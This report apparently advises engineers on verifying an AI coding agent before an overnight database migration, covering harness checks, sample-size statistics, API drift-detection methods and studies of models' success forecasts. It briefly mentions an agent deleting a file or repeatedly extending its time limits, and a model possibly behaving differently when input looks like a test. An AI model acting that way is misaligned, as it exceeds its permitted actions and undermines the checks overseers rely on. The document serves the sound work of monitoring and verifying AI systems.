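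Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes but doesn't try to get past the check, and recommends a sandbox for hostile agents. The rules also don't test whether an action is right, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong table passes all of them.

Fixed rules work best where the answer is a fact that software can look up. Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, placed 25 such rules around an in-car assistant. One rule blocks any destination code that did not appear in an earlier tool result. Given three tries at each of 30 test tasks, the assistant succeeded at least once on 24 tasks and all three times on 16, compared with 20 and 15 for the baseline. Ambiguous requests had the lowest rate of success on all three tries, 4 out of 10. Software could confirm that the assistant had asked the driver a question, but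 not whether it had needed to ask.

That system uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which can introduce errors. On one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The shop's checklist is short enough for the engineers to write the rules themselves.

### The checklist against the known faults

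The table applies the checklist to the faults from the Claude, Codex and workplace cases, for a shop that uses a vendor's harness and reaches the model through the vendor's servers. The verdicts are judgements made in hindsight, which favours the checklist because it is easy to think of a check for a known fault.

| Fault | Most relevant check | Would it have caught the fault at handover? |
|---|---|---|
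| Quantisation that lowers quality | Model identity and settings | Only if the vendor reports the precision |
| Steps at different precision disagree | Known-answer computation | Rarely, because the fault is intermittent |
| Requests go to the wrong kind of server | Known-answer computation | Rarely |
| Server or sampling fault leads to wrong tokens | Known-answer computation | Rarely, because the fault is intermittent |
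| Older machines perform slightly worse | None | No |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Model identity and settings | Yes, if the check reads the value in effect |
| System prompt instruction that reduces quality | Hash of the instructions | Yes, as a change of unknown effect |
| Subtasks go to a weaker model | Model identity and settings | Yes, if the harness exposes the setting |
| Harness discards earlier reasoning | Session history | Only in a session that has already been idle |
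| Repeated compaction loses information | Session history | Only compactions that have already happened |
| Missing password or permission, or stale data | Tool access and round trip | Yes, but stale data only if the check sets an age limit |
| Too many connected tools | Hash of the instructions | Yes, if the tested version had fewer tools |
| Agent deletes a file, or keeps extending time limits | None | No |

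The checklist works well for harness settings and tools, where it would clearly catch five of the thirteen faults under the stated conditions. It works badly for faults on the vendor's servers. During the August 2025 routing error, a single test question would probably have reached the right kind of server, and even on the wrong kind the model might have answered correctly.

A start-up check may also catch a change and still have little effect. With such a check, the engineers would have seen in April 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had changed, but they would probably have accepted the new text because Anthropic's own tests had shown no decline. The check would have helped only if they had treated any untested change as a reason to wait.

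### Faults that the checker shares

A fault in a tool can spoil both its work and the check on that work if the check reads a report the tool wrote. *Research-Native by Construction* calls this "self-certification". For example, if the harness only looks for the line "ten test orders converted" in the log of the shop's migration script, the script could pass without converting any orders. The harness should instead read the ten orders from the new table.

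The stored result can contain the fault too. If the engineers had recorded their reference hash while Anthropic's brevity instruction was in place, the harmful prompt would have passed every check, and the first alarm would have come when Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Similarly, a harness that caches recent tool results may pass a database test while the database is down, unless each round trip uses a new random value.

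If a check crashes before a handover, it should count as a failure, because the engineers have learned nothing about the item it was supposed to test. In the in-car system of Bouchekir and colleagues, a rule that crashes produces no finding, so a defective rule can't block a sound action. That may suit a driver who wants a window closed.

Ma and colleagues faced the same problem in their hardware study, since a machine that calculates wrongly might also compare two numbers wrongly. They therefore ran every comparison on the sound machine. The shop could similarly have the harness collect the results and a small script on another computer compare them. If that script also holds the database password and releases it only after a pass, a fault in the harness can't bypass the block. Moving the comparison outside the agent makes the check partly an external probe, but the check still wouldn't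 reveal a fault on the vendor's servers that leaves the collected results unchanged.

### Why a correct configuration can still perform badly

Most items on the checklist check that tonight's agent matches a stored description. *Guard* (2026) shows that such a match may reveal little about performance, even for hardware. Operators commonly test machines with short artificial workloads, but some machines pass and then lag behind the others throughout a long training job, slowing the whole cluster. *Guard* calls these machines "grey nodes" and finds them with a longer test that measures end-to-end performance.

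An AI agent has more ways to be correctly configured and still work badly. Anthropic sent the brevity instruction exactly as intended and chose medium effort deliberately. A prompt that suits one model may suit its successor less well. The agent may also have every tool it needs and choose badly among them. Comparing the agent's configuration with the stored description won't reveal these problems if the description includes the settings that cause them. Finding them requires giving the agent work that resembles the migration and scoring the result.

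## Tests of the model run from outside

The shop's monitoring service can test the agent from outside in two ways. It can give the agent tasks with known answers and count the successes. This measures what the engineers care about, but it takes hundreds of tasks to detect a small decline. The service can also send short prompts and compare the answers statistically with earlier ones. This can detect tiny changes for less than a cent, but it can't show whether a change made the agent worse. Neither test needs the model's activations, which linear probes require.

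### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose the agent succeeded at 90% of its tasks in the original evaluation, and the engineers want to know whether that rate has fallen. They have to choose a false-alarm rate and a hit rate for a decline of a given size, which statisticians call the test's power. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If p₀ is the old success rate and p₁ is the lower rate the engineers want to detect, the number of tasks is approximately:

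n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance. The two constants are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The first would be larger if the engineers also wanted to detect improvements.

For a fall from 90% to 70%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.458 = 0.879. Dividing by 0.20 and squaring gives 19.3, so the engineers need about 20 tasks. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the numerator is 0.777 and the divisor is only 0.03, so they need about 670 tasks.

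With 20 tasks, the engineers could raise the alarm when the agent fails five or more. An agent that still succeeds 90% of the time would trigger the alarm in 4.3% of tests. One whose success rate has fallen to 70% would trigger it in 76% of tests, slightly less than the target because the formula is approximate.

The formula also assumes that the engineers know the old success rate exactly. If they estimated it from an equally small set of tasks, each round has to be about twice as large, with 49 tasks to detect the fall to 70% and about 1,400 to detect the fall to 87%.

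Fewer tasks are needed to detect a decline when the agent almost always passes them. By an exact calculation, about 140 such tasks are enough to detect a fall in the pass rate from 99% to 96%. This is a good statistical reason to use regression tests, provided a degraded agent would fail some of the tasks.

A perfect score on a small number of runs is also weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 20 perfect rehearsals of the migration, the engineers still can't rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. They would need 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

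### Task tests in practice

Marginlab, a site that tracks Claude Code, runs 50 SWE-Bench-Pro tasks a day directly in the program customers use. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the site treats a change in one day's score as statistically significant only if it is at least about 13.8 percentage points. The threshold is 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400. At 50 tasks a day, the site would need more than two weeks to detect a 3-point drop like the one from Claude Code's brevity instruction, which Anthropic withdrew after four days.

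If Marginlab's data show the pass rate slipping while the number of tool calls jumps, the agent may be trying more actions to solve the same tasks. A struggling agent may take longer on tasks before it starts to fail them, so the shop's monitoring service should record tool calls and running time as well as passes and failures.

Another public tracker, AI Stupid Level, combines results over time. Its *AI drift detection* reports that none of its 75 detectors, which covered 25 models, had fired as of 8 November 2026. A detector needs ten days of results before it starts working and fires only after a sustained fall. The lack of alerts could mean that no model got worse, or that any declines were too small or too brief to trigger a detector. The detectors can't reveal a fault that began earlier the same day.

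Frequent testing also costs money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models on a general benchmark four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A business could easily afford the total of about $200 before a risky migration, but long agent tasks usually cost much more to run than benchmark questions.

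Benchmark scores are particularly poor at distinguishing a quantised model from the original. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, conclude that raw scores can't expose a provider that covertly substitutes another version of a model. The sample-size formula helps to explain this, since most tests are too small to detect a loss of one or two points. This is partly reassuring for an operator, because a quantised model with the same score may do the tested work just as well. But most such benchmarks ask for short answers, and some users report that quantisation does more harm in long pieces of text, which are closer to an overnight migration.

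Comparing results question by question can detect changes that the average misses, because an altered model may do better on some questions and worse on others. As a baseline for their own method, Chauvin and colleagues asked 100 algebra questions ten times each and compared the accuracy on each question. They tested 290 altered versions of five small models, made by fine-tuning (further training), removing weights or adding random noise. The comparison had an AUROC of 0.88. Running it hourly at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices would cost $332 a year.

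A task test also needs a scoring rule that matches what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's automatic tests with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts. Maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written changes that passed. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, and METR adjusts its figures for this. The shop's rehearsal should fail the agent for anything the engineers wouldn't accept in the morning, such as a migration with correct totals but no way to undo it.

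### Comparing samples of text

A sound model can word its answers differently each time, so *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole samples of answers. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts to the service being tested and to a trusted source, which can be the original weights on the tester's own computer or the same service at an earlier date. The second option matters for the shop because nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has the weights of their main models.

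The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes a distance between the two samples, comparing only answers to the same prompt:

distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two old answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two new answers, but an old and a new answer agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about the same and the distance should be close to zero.

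To see how large the distance could be by chance, the tester mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again. The tester repeats this many times and concludes that something has changed if fewer than 5% of the random splits gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%.

Gao and colleagues prompted the model with 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collected ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. Their test had a median power of 77.4% to detect several kinds of quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text, so a tester doesn't always need prompts on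 the subject of the fine-tuning.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different distributions of answers from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more from the original than a different model would have. The result doesn't show how many of the eleven gave worse answers.

A single missing character can throw off a test that counts matching positions. Zhu and colleagues found this on a live service, where the test flagged one provider's Mistral model as different from the original in every run. The provider's software was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the test raised an alarm in only 21% of runs.

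### Ranks and log probabilities

Zhu and colleagues' own test is less sensitive to formatting, but it needs a copy of the model on the tester's computer. For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the local copy. The test then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local model. A token has rank 1 if the local model gave it the highest probability at that position, rank 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.

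The tester next ranks the service's answer among the 100 local ones by how surprising it is. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests that the service is running something else.

The researchers measured the test's power while varying the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, then averaged the results. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantised to 4 bits, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions, which is close to what false alarms alone would produce. Hidden system prompts that disable a model's safety training were much easier to detect, with an average power of at least 0.86. On live services, the test found clear differences at two providers of a Llama model, but none at one provider of a Mistral model and one provider of a Gemma model.

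*DiFR* (2025) notes that this test needs the reference model's token probabilities, whereas model equality testing needs only text. Both tests compare distributions. A stricter check uses the service's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, to predict the exact tokens the service should produce. If the shop's agent runs on Claude or GPT, the shop has neither the weights nor the seed.

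Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These provide far more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and repeat this ten times. They average the log probability of each candidate token and compare the averages with those from ten earlier requests. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because the other requests a server is handling affect the arithmetic, so the method also randomly splits the results to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance.

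On the 290 altered models, log-probability tracking had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. However, the researchers designed the alterations themselves and included no quantised models or server faults. Access is also limited, because only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began refusing requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models.

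The researchers then tested 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. Nearly all were in models with public weights, and none were in the 19 OpenAI services. The researchers set a very high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed smaller changes. Two of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 changes were real, and whether any affected quality.

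### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves almost the same sensitivity with text alone. It sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the software chooses among tokens, to zero, so the software should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, the answer is then the same every time, even after a small change to the model.

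On some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic then determine which one the model outputs, so the answer varies between requests. A slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always outputs the same token. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from such a prompt becomes arbitrarily strong relative to the noise, while the signal from an ordinary prompt disappears.

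Testers find suitable prompts by sending random single tokens three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The later test sends five of these prompts three times each. Suppose the model is equally likely to give either of two answers to each prompt. An unchanged model then has a 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% chance of giving the same answer all three times, so this result on one prompt is poor evidence of a change. The chance of it happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%. Real prompts are less evenly split, and the actual method compares the frequencies of the answers.

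The method had an AUROC of 0.90 on a larger set of altered models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 live services. They failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because users of those services can't see the first token the model produces.

In a separate trial, the researchers tested 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is better evidence than the earlier study had. But the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which is too slow for a same-day handover. Many services also seemed to behave differently at a temperature of exactly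 zero than just above it, so the test may not run the same software as the agent's ordinary requests.

### One-word answers

Models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, collecting 326,047 answers for $34.44. The distribution of a model's answers could be used to identify it.

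With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set a threshold at which the test wrongly accepted 7.3% of different models and wrongly rejected 7.3% of matching ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates rose to 10.6%. An operator who ran the full test every night would get a false alarm about once every two weeks.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' fingerprints were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could explain such differences without any dishonesty.

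*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test for companies that resell access to models. The test uses five questions with a limited choice of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the developer's official service. For each question, a standard chi-squared test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. The method then combines the five probabilities, giving most weight to the strongest evidence because some questions may not distinguish a given pair of models.

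The researchers tried this on 16 recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They let each model pose as each of the others, which gave 240 combinations. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct.

The results are impressive, but telling two different models apart is much easier than detecting a slightly degraded copy of one model. The experiments were also run under controlled conditions rather than on suspect commercial services. Bruckner and Miao et al. both turned off the model's reasoning where they could, but a coding agent would normally use it.

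The table compares what an operator needs for each method. The yearly costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices, and the other costs are for a single test.

| Method | What the tester needs | New requests per test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Text, and a trusted or earlier sample | 250 | Less than $1 |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, and the original weights on a local computer | 100, plus 10,000 answers from the local copy | No figure |
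| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year |
| Tied prompts (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text at temperature zero, and an earlier sample | 15 | $2.20 a year |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | Text, and a trusted sample | 240 in a typical test | From a fraction of a cent to a few cents |
| Limited-choice answers (Miao and colleagues) | Text, and a trusted sample | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 |

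### What a detected change means

A change in a model's answers may be harmless. In one of the 37 cases that Chauvin and colleagues found, the tokens had new names but the same probabilities, probably because the provider had superficially changed the software that divides text into tokens. Like a check against a stored hash, the test can also flag a repair if the reference sample was taken while the fault was present.

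Miao and colleagues tested how their method responds when only the model's settings change. The test sometimes rejected the model after a neutral system prompt was added or the temperature changed slightly. With DeepSeek's Flash model, moderate changes such as an instruction to answer directly led to rejection at least 99% of the time. But some changes that the researchers classed as large, a category that includes added personas and long additional context, passed every time with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or the DeepSeek model. How often the test rejects a model is therefore a poor guide to how much a change matters for the work.

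A match with the old sample can show that a model is unchanged, but it is no evidence that the model is competent at a new task. The test may also miss a fault elsewhere in the system. *The Name Is Not the Model* describes a case in which the decisive safety component was in the software around the model. Comparing the model's output with a reference would have confirmed that it was the right model but missed that component. This single case, with 100 trials, shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

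Tests run from outside can also miss rare faults. At the 0.8% rate of Anthropic's routing error, an average of two in 250 independent test requests would have gone to the wrong kind of server, and two odd answers would hardly change the distribution. With sticky routing, sending the questions within the agent's own session would make them more likely to reach the agent's server, but would also add them to the agent's context.

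A recognisable probe may not represent normal service. A provider's system could handle familiar test prompts differently from customers' work, by design or by accident, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Even without special treatment, a single letter sent every hour has little in common with a long session full of files and commands. Probes should therefore resemble real work. The shop should use varied tasks of realistic length from its past jobs, and send them with the same account, harness and settings that the agent will use tonight. Short statistical tests can only partly meet this standard, so the engineers shouldn't rely on them alone.

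### A cheap alarm before an expensive test

Chauvin and colleagues intend users to run their 2025 method often and investigate further when it raises an alert. This would suit the shop, because large task tests are expensive and the engineers can run them only occasionally. Between those tests, the cheap test gives them some evidence about whether the model is still the one they tested.

A week before the migration, the engineers could give the agent a large set of rehearsal tasks on copies of old orders. On the same day, the monitoring service would collect reference samples of short answers, using the account and settings planned for the migration. It could collect one sample through the harness and another directly from the model. If later samples differed from the reference only when collected through the harness, that would point to a change in the harness. With some models, though,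 a changed system prompt may leave short answers almost the same, so this comparison could miss it.

The service would repeat the cheap test every day and again at 9 p.m. on the day of the migration. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, hourly tests would produce more than one false alarm a day. The engineers can avoid most of these by repeating any test that raises an alarm. If the two results are independent, an unchanged model fails both only 0.25% of the time, while a lasting change will usually show up again. A brief fault may not, so the engineers should record any alarm that disappears on the second try.

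At nine, the agent should also do 20 rehearsal tasks in the complete harness, whether or not there has been an alarm. The simpler test can't detect a broken tool or an agent that chooses badly among its tools. If the agent succeeded at 90% of the tasks in the original evaluation, five or more failures among the 20 would be a reason to stop.

If the alarm persists, the old evaluation may no longer apply, even if the 20 tasks go well. The engineers should then run a larger set. Its size depends on the smallest decline that would matter to them and how much harm a delay would do. By the earlier formula, the engineers would need about 70 tasks to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Several copies of the agent can do the tasks at the same time, but if they can't finish before eleven, the migration should wait. If the changed model passes, the engineers can accept it and record a new reference sample.

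## Asking the model whether it will succeed

The engineers can get a success forecast with one question, which is quicker than preparing and running rehearsal tasks. Before work starts, they show the agent the migration, ask how likely it is to complete the job correctly, and write down the answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the shop's agent has made forecasts for six earlier jobs. The numbers are invented.

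| Job | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename archived files | 95% | Success |
| Rebuild the search index | 90% | Success |
| Merge duplicate customers | 90% | Failure |
| Update tax rates | 85% | Success |
| Convert old invoices | 80% | Failure |
| Move supplier records | 70% | Failure |

The agent's average forecast was 85%, but it completed only half of the jobs, so it was overconfident by 35 percentage points. It was much better at discrimination, which means giving higher forecasts to the jobs it can do. There are nine ways to pair a successful job with a failed one. The successful job has the higher forecast in seven pairs, the failed job has the higher forecast in one, and one pair is tied. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9 = 0.83.

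The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. These six forecasts score 0.33. Giving every job a 50% chance, which is the agent's overall success rate, would score 0.25, even though those forecasts don't rank the jobs.

If the engineers subtract 35 points from each of the agent's forecasts, the score improves to 0.21 and the AUROC stays the same. Engineers can therefore use good records of past jobs to correct consistent overconfidence, but not poor ranking.

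### Forecasts before the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

More capable models did not generally make better forecasts. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked them worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the whole task before answering, and its answer would no longer be a forecast.

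Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models use their forecasts sensibly. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered.

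Models could see the results of their earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers almost as often as before, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose even though its ranking of the tasks hadn't improved. Declining at random wouldn't have earned anything, so the gain came from making better use of its existing ranking.

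All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. This suggests that letting an agent decide whether to take a job won't correct an optimistic forecast.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that models kept attempting reasoning problems beyond their ability instead of refusing them. One model, gpt-oss-120b, did not refuse even when its instructions encouraged it to admit ignorance. Telling a model to decline the migration if it is too difficult would therefore be a weak safeguard.

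### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues ran ten models on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked for a new forecast of success after every tool call. Most models' forecasts didn't improve as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, then slowly gained it on tasks they would fail. Their ranking of tasks by likelihood of success therefore improved at first and later became worse than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

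In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and a second agent, built on the same model, estimate the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run or change it. It made one estimate before the work, three during it and one after seeing the finished patch. In another version, they instructed the second agent to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

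The table gives the average estimates and how well they ranked the tasks.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
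| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini completed 22% of the tasks, but after the work it estimated its chance of having succeeded at 77% on average. Its forecasts before the work were even worse. They averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy tasks and hard ones.

With all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the tasks better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch can distract a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw a sensible-looking patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

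The evidence for this difference is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the differences between forecasts and ordinary reviews was statistically significant. Even with no real difference, the results of three independent comparisons would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence with every model, but it didn't always make the estimates better at separating working patches from failed ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so subtracting a fixed number would have had nearly the same effect. Estimates fell more for failed patches than for working ones with Gemini (18 points versus 5) and Claude (16 versus 8), as they should after a useful review, but these differences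 weren't statistically significant either. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

A bug search needs something to examine, so it can't replace a forecast made from the task description alone. But if the agent writes the migration script in the afternoon, a second copy of the model could search the script for bugs before the handover at eleven.

Estimates made during the work fell, unlike those of the Sonnet models, which rose. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The drop was similar whether the agent later succeeded or failed. The difference from the Sonnet models may arise because they were judging their own work, whereas here a second agent was reading an unfinished record. Applying a correction learned in one set-up to the other would be risky.

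Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. On 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed beforehand on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Late estimates are much better in some kinds of work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step of web research tasks. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and reached 0.85 at the end. The agents often dropped one line of search and started another, so their early confidence was about an approach they didn't end up using. An agent that has found a page confirming its answer also has better evidence than a reviewer who can't run the code. A migration could produce similar evidence if the agent compares the old and new records at the end, but that would be too late to inform the decision to hand over control.

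### Results for newer models

The models in these coding studies are about a year old or older. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, and two small models. Each model read the description of a terminal task, in which an agent works by typing commands, and forecast its success before acting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, and the small models by 22 to 41 points.

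GLM-5.2 is therefore much better calibrated than the small models, but its forecasts may still be less useful than its past success rate. Its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21 (lower is better). Forecasting its 72.8% success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20.

Individual forecasts varied in accuracy, and a weak model could give the same forecast as a strong one on the same task. On one task, GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% chance of success and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once. On another, both forecast 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

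Newer models do better at stating their confidence in answers to questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), almost the same as a human tester's 0.105. Stating 76% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.18, so the model's stated confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The comparison involves only one person, and judging an answer to a question is very different from predicting the outcome of hundreds of commands.

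There seems to be no comparable published study of success forecasts by the strongest closed models of late 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a related question, how long a task would take them, and found that they mostly overestimated. Models can thus be too optimistic about success and too pessimistic about time, so the shop's engineers should record the two kinds of forecast separately if the migration has to finish by seven.

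### Training forecasts on outcomes

A developer can also train a model to make better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small Qwen model in ALFWorld, a simulated environment in which the agent acts through text. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its current attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task during training. After an attempt ended, each forecast c earned a reward based on the outcome, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

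reward = 1 − (c − outcome)²

If the true chance of success is p and the agent forecasts c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so the agent earns most by stating the true probability. With a 20% chance of success, the agent earns 0.84 on average if it forecasts 20% and 0.35 if it forecasts 90%.

Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, without reducing the share of tasks completed. Hathidara measured this error by grouping similar forecasts and averaging the gap between forecast and success rate across the groups.

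Much of this improvement came from the agents learning that success was rare. Their average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

After training, the agents were also better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training.

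These scores pool different tasks, which can make forecasts look more informative than they are. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times, forecasting 90% each time, and succeeds nine times. It also attempts a hard task ten times, forecasting 10% each time, and succeeds once. In 81 of the 100 possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success was on the easy task and the failure on the hard one, so the success has the higher forecast. The forecasts tie in another 18 pairs, and the failure has the higher forecast in one. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. But within either task, the AUROC is 0.5 because every forecast is the same.

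Hathidara separated ranking tasks from ranking attempts at the same task and found that the improvement in ALFWorld was mainly in ranking tasks. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.60, not distinguishable from chance. This is partly unavoidable, since all attempts at a task begin with the same text and differ at the first step only in the action taken. In TextWorld, another text environment, training improved first-step forecasts within tasks, but the advantage disappeared over the whole attempt.

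Pooling steps from different stages of the work also makes AUROC harder to interpret. In ALFWorld, a rule that only counted steps had a higher pooled AUROC than the trained agents' confidence, because an attempt that has gone on for a long time has usually gone wrong. But the rule was no better than chance over the first three steps.

### Confidence in a degraded model

To detect whether the agent has become worse, the engineers need to compare its forecasts for the same task at different times. The migration is as hard tonight as it was last week, so a useful forecast would have to fall because the agent itself had become worse.

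Studies of compression provide some evidence on whether damage to a model necessarily makes it less certain. Compression reduces the computing resources a model needs, either by quantising its weights or by removing some of them (pruning). Researchers have usually measured confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer, rather than by asking it to forecast its success.

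Mild quantisation seems to have little effect on average confidence. Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, quantised four models of about seven billion weights each to 4 bits. On one benchmark, average confidence changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and confidence in wrong answers stayed around 95%. The probability that the LLaMA model assigned to the correct answer did fall slightly, from 57% to 54%.

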